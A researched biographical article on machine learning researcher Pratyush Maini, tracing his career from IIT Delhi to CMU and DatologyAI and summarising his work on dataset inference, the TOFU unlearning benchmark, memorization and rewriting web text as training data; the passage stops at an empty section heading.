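# Pratyush Maini: career and research

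## Education, internships and posts from IIT Delhi to DatologyAI

Pratyush Maini is a machine learning researcher who studies the data that language models learn from. His best-known work includes dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given dataset, and TOFU, a benchmark for methods that make a model forget. He has also led work on rewriting web pages as training text ("Rephrasing the Web" and BeyondWeb) and on SafeLM, a language model whose training data he and his colleagues filtered and rewrote for safety. On his home page in April 2026, Maini called himself a PhD candidate in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and a founding member of DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for other firms' models.

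A few terms recur throughout Maini's work. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, which it processes as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Finetuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, to specialise it or change its behaviour. A small research model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might be pretrained on 200 billion tokens and then finetuned on a dataset of 300 million. Data curation means choosing, filtering, mixing and rewriting training data so that a model learns more from each token. Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. In Maini's work, it is mostly existing documents that a model has rephrased.

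### The path to Carnegie Mellon

Most of the dates in Maini's career come only from *Pratyush Maini*, a copy of his professional profile on the recruiting site Stackforce. The copy appears to date from about April 2026, based on its running totals of months in each job.

| Dates | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | B.Tech in computer science | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi |
| May–July 2018 | Research intern | EPFL, Lausanne |
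| December 2018–January 2019 | Research intern | CMU, Pittsburgh |
| May–July 2019 | Research and development intern | Samsung Electronics, Suwon |
| May–September 2020 | Research intern | University of Toronto (remote) |
| October 2020–August 2021 | Computer vision research engineer | Samsung Electronics, South Korea |
| September 2021 onwards | Doctoral researcher | CMU |
| May–September 2023 | Research intern | Apple, Cupertino |
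| January 2024 onwards | Founding member of technical staff | DatologyAI, Redwood City |

Other evidence supports several of the posts, but not the months given for them. The NS Foundation, an Indian scholarship body, confirms the IIT Delhi degree in a short profile, *Pratyush Maini*, and adds that a Khorana scholarship paid for the CMU internship. The Toronto and Apple internships both led to papers with researchers there. The copied profile is the only evidence for the two spells at Samsung and the summer at EPFL.

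His earliest research was closer to biology than to language. At IIT Delhi he took part in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and won a bronze medal. At EPFL, the Swiss technical university, he worked on software to reduce the computation needed for gene sequencing. According to Stackforce, he sped up one step, protein alignment, more than sixfold.

### Why pooling helps a recurrent network

Maini wrote his first paper on language, *Why and When Should You Pool?*, at IIT Delhi. He worked on it with Keshav Kolluru, Danish Pruthi and Mausam, the IIT Delhi professor who reportedly supervised his undergraduate thesis. The paper appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2020, a conference on natural language processing.

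The paper is about recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector, the hidden state, after each word. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads in both directions. To label a film review as positive or negative, a plain BiLSTM uses the last state from each direction, so it has to retain information from the middle of the review until it reaches one end. Pooling instead combines the states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from every position. The network can average them, take the largest value in each coordinate, or use attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns.

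Practitioners already knew that pooling improved accuracy. To find out why, Maini and his co-authors examined the gradient, the signal used to update each part of a network during training. In a plain BiLSTM, little of the gradient reached the middle words early in training. Pooling connects every position directly to the output, so the gradient could reach those words.

They then padded reviews with unrelated Wikipedia text so that the informative words sat in the middle of a long passage. The plain BiLSTM did badly on these, especially with few training examples, while the pooled networks did much better. The paper also introduces a variant called max-attention, which takes the largest value in each coordinate to form a query vector $q$, then weights each position in proportion to $\exp(q \cdot h_t)$, so that states resembling the query count for more. Max-attention was the most effective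 method they tried. This work had limited practical use because transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language work by 2020.

### Defending against several attacks at once

Maini wrote his other main undergraduate paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (ICML 2020), with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, both at CMU. It concerns image classifiers. A preprint was out by September 2019, two years before Maini started his doctorate under Kolter. The collaboration probably began with the internship in Pittsburgh.

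An attacker can often make a classifier mistake one object for another by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. A perturbation model is the set of alterations that the defender assumes the attacker may make. Write the alteration as a vector $\delta$, with one entry for each pixel value, and let $\epsilon$ be the attacker's budget. The paper covers three such sets:

- $\ell_\infty$: no single pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change.
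- $\ell_2$: the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- $\ell_1$: the absolute changes add up to at most $\epsilon$, so the attacker may alter a few pixels heavily.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images that an attack has already altered. Its weakness is that a classifier hardened against $\ell_\infty$ changes may still fail against $\ell_1$ changes of a size that matters. Maini, Wong and Kolter therefore trained against the union of the three sets. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, images $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$ and a loss $L$ that grows as the prediction gets worse, the aim is

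$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_\infty \cup \Delta_2 \cup \Delta_1} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Finding the inner maximum is the difficult step. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had proposed running a separate attack for each set, then training on either the worst of the resulting images or all of them. Both methods can leave a classifier well protected against one kind of change but poorly protected against another.

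The CMU method, multi steepest descent, merges the attacks into one. Starting from the current $\delta$, it computes the step that raises the loss fastest under each of the three measures. It projects each of the three candidates back into its own set, keeps the one with the highest loss, and repeats from there. One attack can therefore take two $\ell_\infty$ steps followed by an $\ell_1$ step, which three separate attacks cannot do. The classifier trains on the final image.

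On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting classifier got 47.0% of test images right under attack, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method. An image counted as right only if the classifier withstood all three kinds of attack on it, with budgets of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. This is a clear gain, but the classifier still failed on more than half the images, and stronger attacks than those the three researchers ran could lower its score.

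Maini returned to the problem with Xinyun Chen, Bo Li and Dawn Song in a paper for the UAI conference in 2022. A single classifier that resists every kind of change resists each one less well than a specialized classifier would. So they used one network to predict which kind of alteration an image carries and pass the image to a classifier trained against that kind. An attacker then has to fool both stages, and changes that fool the first tend to be weaker against the second. They reported an improvement of more than 5% over earlier defences against the union of attacks.

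### Toronto, and the theft of models

The remote internship in 2020 was with Nicolas Papernot, who works on the security and privacy of machine learning at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. It led to *Data-Free Model Extraction* (CVPR 2021), which Maini wrote with Jean-Baptiste Truong, Robert Walls and Papernot. Model extraction means copying someone else's model by sending it queries and training on its outputs. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had data similar to the owner's, but this method doesn't need any. A generator network creates images on which the outputs of the copy and the original differ, the copy trains to match the original's outputs, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10 the copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy after 20 million queries, and on photographs of house numbers it reached 99% after 2 million.

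Dataset inference, which Maini developed with Mohammad Yaghini and Papernot, takes the owner's side of the same problem.

### The doctorate, and the turn to data

At CMU his advisers are Kolter and Zachary Lipton. The OpenAI Cybersecurity Award partly funds his research, and Maini says its goal is to make machine learning systems trustworthy enough to use safely outside the laboratory.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (NeurIPS 2022), an early paper from Maini's PhD with Saurabh Garg, Lipton and Kolter, studies what makes a training example hard. An example may be hard because it is mislabelled or because it is rare, such as a dog breed that appears only twice in a dataset. Anyone cleaning a dataset wants to remove the mislabelled examples and keep the rare ones. The usual measures, such as how long a network takes to learn an example, do not reliably distinguish the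 two because both take a long time to learn.

The paper measures how soon a network forgets an example after learning it. The data is split at random into two parts. A network trains on the first part until it has learned the examples there, then continues training on only the second. For each example in the first part, the second-split forgetting time is the epoch (a full pass through the data) after which the network always gets it wrong.

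Mislabelled examples were forgotten quickly, plausibly because the new data contains many similar examples with correct labels, which overwrite the error. Rare examples took longer to be forgotten, because little in the new data contradicts them. Removing the quickly forgotten examples improved accuracy on new data. The measure ranked examples similarly across network designs and random seeds, but only with a large learning rate, meaning big adjustments at each training step.

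Maini says the paper was nominated for best paper at the NeurIPS conference itself, while the talk he lists next to the nomination was at SCIS, a workshop on spurious correlations. The paper is not among the conference's outstanding papers for 2022, so the evidence for the nomination is his own account. Ari Morcos, who later co-founded DatologyAI, was the senior author of one paper that did win that year, on how pruning a dataset can beat the usual returns from scale.

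By 2023 Maini was working on data selection directly. T-MARS, which he developed with Sachin Goyal, Lipton, Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan, is a filter for the image-and-caption pairs that vision models train on. Many captions just repeat words printed in the picture, and a model trained on such pairs learns to read text but learns little about what things look like. T-MARS masks the text, checks whether the rest of the picture still fits the caption, and discards the pair if it doesn't.

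In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (CVPR 2024), the same five people concluded that how strictly to filter data depends on the computing budget. With a small budget, it is better to keep only the best data. With a large one, the model sees that small set repeatedly and learns less each time, until fresh data of lower quality becomes more useful. A data curation company has to solve a similar problem for each of its customers.

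### His role at DatologyAI

Maini spent the summer of 2023 at Apple, where he worked on "Rephrasing the Web". He joined DatologyAI in January 2024, about a month before the company was publicly announced. He is not a co-founder, although some online profiles call him one. DatologyAI names three co-founders: Morcos, the chief executive, who came from Meta's AI research group and DeepMind; Bogdan Gaza, the chief technology officer, a former Amazon and Twitter engineer; and Matthew Leavitt, who had headed data research at MosaicML.

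Maini and the NS Foundation both describe him as a "founding member" of DatologyAI. Stackforce lists him as "Co-Founder" in its headline but as "Founding Member of Technical Staff" in its job entry. The headline is almost certainly wrong, because the job entry matches the other sources and "member of technical staff" is a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies. He was an early employee on the research side.

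DatologyAI sells software that filters customers' data and generates synthetic data from it, which are also subjects Maini publishes on. The company argues that better data can substitute for more computing power. Its commercial interest is relevant to his papers since 2024, especially where they compare the company's own data with someone else's.

He has done the job and the doctorate at the same time. His home page lists his location as 70% California, 20% Pittsburgh and 10% Delhi. In 2026 he also guided a DatologyAI project on whether an organisation should mix its own scarce documents into pretraining or save them for finetuning. Christina Baek ran the experiments.

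The latest dated evidence is from April 2026, when he was in the fifth year of his PhD and still described himself as a candidate. It is unclear whether he has defended his thesis since.

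## Testing what a model was trained on and making it forget

### Dataset inference as proof of theft

Dataset inference began as a way to prove that someone had stolen a model. In *Dataset Inference*, a product of the Toronto internship, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) relied on the fact that a model's owner, unlike a thief, still has the training data. Any copy carries some trace of that data, however the thief made it, so the owner can run the suspect model on the original training examples and look for signs that it has learned from them.

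They used distance from the decision boundary as the sign. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and a decision boundary is the border between two regions. Training pushes each training example away from the boundaries, because a greater distance lowers the loss. Examples the model wasn't trained on therefore lie closer to a boundary on average.

The paper proves this for a simple linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and $D$ coordinates of noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training adds every example, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to the classifier's weights, so the noise goes into the weights too. When the classifier is tested on a training example, the example's noise is multiplied by its own copy in the weights, which adds $D\sigma^2$ to the expected margin. The noise in a new example is unrelated to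 the noise in the weights, so it adds zero on average.

For a single example, noise from all the other examples swamps this difference, so the accuracy of guessing whether that example was in the training set falls towards 50% as the set grows. But the average over the whole training set stays informative however large the set is.

Deep networks have no simple formula for the margin, so the three researchers estimated it with a method called Blind Walk. The owner takes an image, picks a random direction and moves the image that way in steps until the suspect model changes its answer. The distance travelled is the estimate. The owner does this thirty times per image, and a small network turns the thirty distances into one score for how much the image looks like a training example. A t-test then checks whether the average scores for the owner's private training images and for public images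 differ by more than chance would explain. The result is either a finding of theft or "inconclusive".

They tested six kinds of theft. Ten images were enough to detect most of them with 95% confidence, and fewer than 50 were usually enough for 99%. The hardest to detect were copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier made by querying the original. For these, Blind Walk with ten images gave a p-value of about 0.1, which falls short of 95% confidence. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference exists. The test did not flag independently trained models, but they tried only one for each dataset, which is a small control.

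### Why a single text reveals so little

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. With language models, the usual evidence is the loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Low loss alone is weak evidence, because a model can predict a cliché well without having been trained on it. Later attacks try to correct for this. Min-K% Prob uses only the least predictable tokens in the text, and other attacks compare the loss with that of a second model or with the loss on a slightly altered copy of the text.

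Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that these attacks did little better than guessing. A language model is typically trained on each text about once, among trillions of tokens, so one text changes the model very little, and the ordinary variation in how predictable texts are hides the change.

Earlier reports of success had relied on a flawed comparison. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are older Wikipedia passages and the non-members date from after a 2023 cut-off. An attack called Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When members and non-members came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. The researchers then replaced the older passages with Wikipedia text that the model had also never seen, and the AUC was still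 0.7, because the attack was detecting the period a text came from.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the same mistake in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, which won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP. They proposed a new membership attack and tested it partly on PatentMIA, a benchmark of patents whose members and non-members come from different periods. Maini and Suri (2025), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, concluded that the method's apparent success does not hold up.

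Testing whether a single example was in the training data remains unreliable even with better benchmarks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* examines a leading attack when at most a tenth of the candidate examples were in the training data. The attack's positive findings often became much less reliable, and the examples it flagged as most exposed changed from one training run to the next.

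### Adding up weak evidence

A signal too weak to settle one case can settle the question for a large group. Suppose, as an invented example, that texts from the training data score 0.05 standard deviations higher than unseen texts on some measure of familiarity. For two groups of $n$ texts each, the t-statistic is about

$$t = 0.05\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With 100 texts in each group, $t$ is about 0.35, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. With 10,000 in each group, $t$ is about 3.5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 5,000 tries.

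*LLM Dataset Inference* applies this idea to a dispute between an author and an AI company, with a trusted arbiter running the test:

1. The author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a validation set of comparable texts that the company cannot have seen, such as rejected drafts. The arbiter divides each set into two parts, A and B.
2. The arbiter runs the A texts through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each one.
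3. A linear regression learns how to weight the 52 scores, with suspect texts labelled 0 and unseen texts labelled 1.
4. The arbiter applies those weights to the B texts and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score lower on average.

The regression is necessary because no single attack worked on every kind of text. An attack that did well on philosophy papers did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The B texts are kept separate because a regression with 52 inputs can pick up accidental patterns in the texts it learns from.

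The arbiter repeats all this with ten random divisions and combines the p-values as $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. This rule is strict because even ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.1, the paper's threshold for a positive finding.

Maini and his co-authors tested the method on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a held-out portion. With 1,000 texts per group, the test gave a p-value below 0.1 for the 12-billion-parameter model on all 20 subsets of the Pile, and often below $10^{-30}$. For more than half the subsets, about 100 texts were enough, so the combined score must separate the groups by at least 0.18 standard deviations, far more than in the invented example. Larger models and models trained on data with duplicates were easier to test, probably because they memorize more.

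To look for false positives, they compared two sets of held-out texts, and no p-value fell below 0.1. This check was fairly easy to pass because it used 500 texts per group instead of 1,000, which makes a false alarm less likely, and because both groups came from the Pile's held-out data, so they matched almost perfectly.

### The trouble with finding unseen text

The test needs unseen text from the same distribution as the suspect text, and real authors rarely have such a good match. A tiny p-value shows only that the model treats the two groups differently, which a difference in subject or date can cause on its own. The p-value limits the rate of false accusations only if the groups match, and an arbiter has no direct way to confirm that they do.

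Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that the 2024 test can easily give false positives. They collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and finetuned a model on 450. They ran the test on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts for comparison. In every configuration, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the tested posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Snippets from the same post are not independent evidence because they share a subject, but the t-test treats them as independent. An author could also cheat by supplying drafts that differ from the published work.

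They solved this by generating the unseen text. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the posts did not work because a classifier could separate the paraphrases from the originals almost perfectly, so they finetuned a model on some of the author's snippets and had it complete other snippets from their opening words. The real endings went into the suspect set and the generated endings into the comparison set. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of endings apart (an AUC of 0.52).

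Even that small difference was enough to skew the original test, so they added a correction. One classifier tries to separate real endings from generated ones using the text alone. A second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the suspect model must have been trained on the real text.

On the blog, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. It also classified all 16 Pile subsets correctly at a threshold of 0.05. But on four subsets that the model had not trained on, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 paper's threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly identified all four as training data.

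In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) prepare a matching comparison set before publication. A document's author uses a language model to rephrase it several times. Each version carries a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. The author publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private.

If a model has not trained on the published version, it has no reason to prefer it to the private ones. For document $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's perplexity on the published version minus its average perplexity on the private versions. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text. The test checks whether the average of $d_i$ is below zero:

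$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the variation between documents, so the test can detect a much smaller effect.

The three researchers added rephrased questions from four benchmarks to 6.7 billion tokens of training text. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the total. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. The 2024 test detected two, even when given unseen questions from the same benchmarks for comparison. STAMP has the firmest statistical basis of these methods because the author chooses at random which version to publish, which makes the published and unpublished versions comparable. However, it cannot help with text that is already published, and a novelist may not want to publish a machine's paraphrase.

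These tests also need the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which a company may not reveal. Two other 2025 papers try to do without them. *Hey, That's My Data!* finetunes the suspect model on part of the disputed data and measures how much its output shifts on the rest, since the shift is larger for data the model was already trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* uses another method that can fail if the developer used less than half of the disputed texts.

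### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

Someone who finds their data in a model may want it removed, but retraining a large model without the data is usually too expensive. Machine unlearning instead means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. To check whether this has worked, a researcher needs to know how the model would have behaved without the data.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made that comparison practical in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a first attempt, it gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers set the birthplaces, genres and other details themselves.

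They finetuned a model on all 200 authors, then tested whether unlearning methods could remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The questions about those authors are the forget set, and the questions about the rest are the retain set. Because no model had been trained on these authors before, the researchers could produce the ideal result, which they called the retain model, by finetuning a fresh copy on the retain set alone.

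TOFU scores a method on two things. Model utility combines performance on the retain set, on real authors and on general facts. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retain model on the forget set, using a quantity called the truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}.$$

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio suggests the model still has the fact, even if it no longer repeats the original wording. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the two models, an idea the researchers took from dataset inference. A high p-value is good here because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models.

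They tried four simple methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which is ordinary training in reverse.
- Gradient difference does the same while also training on the retain set.
- KL minimization raises the loss on the forget set and holds the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were.
- Preference optimization trains the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases like "I do not know the answer".

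None of them worked. When the models had to forget two authors, they stayed useful, but the p-value never reached 0.05, even after ten passes through the data. With 10 or 20 authors, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. One answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running". In a typical run, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, who most resembled those being forgotten, but less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

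### Where a network keeps what it memorizes

Unlearning would be easier if a network kept its memorized examples in one place. Many researchers thought that image classifiers kept them in their last few layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. A network can learn to predict these wrong labels only by memorizing the images.

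They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the memorized wrong labels, so the other layers must have held the information. They then switched off individual neurons, or groups of neurons called channels, until an image's predicted label changed. This took about 5 neurons or channels for a mislabelled image and 16 for a normal one, and the critical neurons were scattered across many layers. Removing a layer is therefore unlikely to make the network forget a memorized example, but removing the right neurons might, if they are identified separately for each example.

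As an alternative, the researchers reserved some neurons for memorizing individual examples during training and switched those neurons off afterwards. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99% to 3%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79% to 83%. But accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 100% to 91%, and many of the images the network now got wrong were unusual ones it had needed to memorize.

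This does not help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. A wrong label on a photograph is also much simpler than a fact about a person. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about which layers matter most. Maini later worked on isolating memorization during language model training, in a 2025 paper with Gaurav Ghosal and Aditi Raghunathan. His safety research avoids the need to remove harmful content by keeping it out of pretraining.

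### Testing the tests

TOFU soon became one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. Thaker, Hu and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Position* (2024) that high scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence of forgetting. They combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, the first about an author the model was supposed to forget and the second about one it was supposed to remember. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model unlearned with preference optimization refused to answer either, and a model using ECO, a newer method that tries to recognize forget-set questions, answered both correctly.

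Thaker and colleagues also tested a keyword filter on TOFU. If the question or the answer names an author the model is supposed to forget, the filter replaces the answer with a refusal. It was right at least 99.7% of the time, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing. They acknowledge that the filter does not meet TOFU's standard, because a model that had never seen these authors would guess instead of refusing. Their criticism is strongest against papers that report only how many questions a model answers or declines.

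Maini was the senior author of *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which tested the metrics used to measure unlearning. The team trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set and 30 without them, then checked how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. They also applied the metrics to about 400 unlearned models before and after two stress tests. One test stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which should not bring a forgotten fact back. The other retrained the model on the forgotten data to see whether it relearned faster than a model that had never seen that data. A score of 1 is best in every column.

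| Metric | Separates the two groups | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (from TOFU) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest, did best overall. TOFU's truth ratio was the best at separating the two groups but did poorly on relearning, because many models that seemed by that measure to have forgotten the facts recovered them suspiciously fast. All these results come from one small model and one set of invented authors, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or real documents.

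Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods using a combined score for memorization, privacy and utility. SimNPO scored highest at 0.53, followed by RMU at 0.52. The retain model, which was never trained on the data to be forgotten, scored 0.58. Gradient difference scored 0.009 because it suppressed the forgotten answers so strongly that the model no longer behaved like one that had never seen them, which reveals what someone tried to remove. The best methods have clearly improved since 2024, but combining the scores differently changes the ranking considerably.

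Researchers have kept using TOFU despite the criticism. In December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called it "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. A good score on TOFU is still weak evidence that a method could remove a real person's data, which may be scattered through a pretraining corpus under several names or with no name attached.

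## Rewriting web text as training data, at Apple and DatologyAI

It is hard to make a trained model forget something, and much of Maini's work concerns the data a model is trained on. Many of the web pages used for training are badly written, few resemble the questions people ask a chatbot, and good ones are scarce compared with the trillions of tokens developers now use. Since his 2023 internship at Apple, Maini has worked on using one language model to rewrite web pages before another model trains on them.

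### The Apple paper

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a method they call WRAP, short for Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training. They gave passages from C4, a large public scrape of the web, to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to rewrite them in one of four styles:

- Easy: simple enough for a toddler.
- Medium: high-quality English like Wikipedia's.
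- Hard: terse and abstruse.
- Question and answer: a conversation that covers the same content.

They kept each passage to 300 tokens at most because Mistral tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained new models on equal parts original and rewritten text. The originals matter because users make typos and web pages contain odd formatting, which a model trained only on clean rewrites would rarely encounter. Models trained without the originals were noticeably worse at predicting several kinds of real text.

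The new models had 128 million, 350 million or 1.3 billion parameters. On eight tests of general understanding, the largest averaged 49.4% with WRAP and 47.4% when trained on the same C4 text without the rewrites. On five tests of specialised knowledge, the averages were 45.5% and 43.1%. Doubling the real C4 text instead of adding rewrites gave almost none of this gain. The researchers estimate that WRAP makes pretraining about three times faster.

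The size of the perplexity gain on the Pile is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports more than 10% and the main text reports about 50%. On C4 itself, the WRAP models did slightly worse, as one would expect when half their training text came from elsewhere.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, about ten points above the C4 model. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the text. If so, the new model learned some facts from Mistral as well as from the web, which complicates their claim that rephrasing, which should change only a text's wording, cannot teach a model new facts.

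Rewriting also takes a lot of computing. Producing 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. The researchers estimate that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 hours, although the processing speed they quote implies closer to 11,000. Rewriting therefore takes longer than training one small model, and makes more sense for a large model or when several models share the text. A rewriter with only 1.8 billion parameters did about as well as Mistral and ran three times faster.

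### The worry about model collapse

Training on model output could make later models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. If one model writes the training text for a second, which then writes it for a third, each reproduces common facts and phrasings more reliably than rare ones, so the rare ones gradually disappear while errors build up.

The risk is greatest when a model generates text from nothing, because all the content then comes from the model's memory. Cosmopedia, an open dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories, is close to this, since its generator started from topics and short prompts and supplied most of the content itself. A rephrasing model starts from a complete document, which supplies the facts and the variety of subjects, so the model can be much smaller. It can still drop an unusual detail or make different writers sound alike.

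Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested both kinds of data in a project at Meta that trained more than 1,000 models. Rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they examined, but mixtures containing generated textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. This supports Maini's preference for rephrasing, though the experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic text, and the theories predict the worst effects after many rounds. Rephrasing is safer because it starts from human writing, an advantage that will weaken as web scrapes include more pages written by models.

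### When good data runs out

A developer short of good data can also filter strictly and repeat what is left. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues measured the limits of this approach for models that learn from images and captions. They modelled a network's error after $n$ examples as $y = an^b + d$, where a more negative $b$ means more useful data. They assumed that repetition shrinks $b$ towards zero, so that after $k$ repeats it is $b \cdot (1/2)^{k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the data's half-life. In one test, a popular filter kept the best 10% of 128 million pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data beat the unfiltered data by 7.5 percentage points. Past 450 million, when the model had seen each retained pair more than 30 times, the unfiltered data did better.

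Rephrasing offers a way round this limit, because a developer can turn one good document into several different ones.

### BeyondWeb

At DatologyAI, Maini and Vineeth Dorna led the research for *BeyondWeb* (2025), which extends WRAP mainly by starting from web pages that the company has already selected for quality and by using a wider range of rewrites. Some turn a page into questions and answers, some make it more like a lesson, and others reorganise it to pack more information into fewer words.

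The team trained models on 60% ordinary web text from a corpus called RedPajama and 40% synthetic text, varying only the synthetic part. It trained the 1-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion. The table gives average percent accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
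| With WRAP (question and answer) | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-Synth | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 3B model trained on BeyondWeb beat every 8B model except those trained on Nemotron-Synth and BeyondWeb. The 8B BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a speedup of 7.7 times. The speedup over Nemotron-Synth was 2.7 times. Both speedups are measured in training tokens and exclude the compute used for rewriting.

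The comparison with WRAP isn't quite fair, because the team applied WRAP to RedPajama, which has had little filtering, and BeyondWeb to a selected part of DCLM, a better corpus. Some of BeyondWeb's lead of about five points therefore comes from the source pages. Its lead of two to three points over Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth is the better measure of what BeyondWeb adds, because Nemotron-Synth also applies several kinds of rewrite to selected pages.

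### What makes synthetic text useful

The team also ran smaller experiments to find out where the gains come from. They trained 1B models on 20 billion tokens, usually half real and half synthetic. Training twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average score of 45.5%, compared with 50.4% for BeyondWeb.

Packing more information into the training text helps a little. Plain summaries of web pages scored 46.7%, close to Cosmopedia's 47.1%, although Cosmopedia used a much larger generator. Asking a model to continue existing passages scored 46.2%, the same as 20 billion tokens of real text with no repetition. This result overstates the method's benefit, because the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens.

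Rewriting the source pages mattered more than their quality. Training on good web text mixed with rewrites of good pages gave a score of 49.2%, compared with 48.6% for rewrites of ordinary pages and 45.6% for ordinary pages that were not rewritten.

Matching the style of chatbot conversations helped only slightly. Conversations make up about 4% of RedPajama, and raising their share to 50% improved scores by 0.9 points, with nearly all of the gain reached at 20%. Variety seems to matter more in long training runs. Models trained on a single kind of rewrite improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained on BeyondWeb kept widening their lead over the RedPajama models.

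The choice of rewriting model made little difference. Data from four models by different developers scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the best data came from the model that itself scored lowest on benchmarks. Increasing the rewriting model's size from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters added 1.5 points, but increasing it from 3 billion to 8 billion added only 0.4.

### Use in Arcee's models

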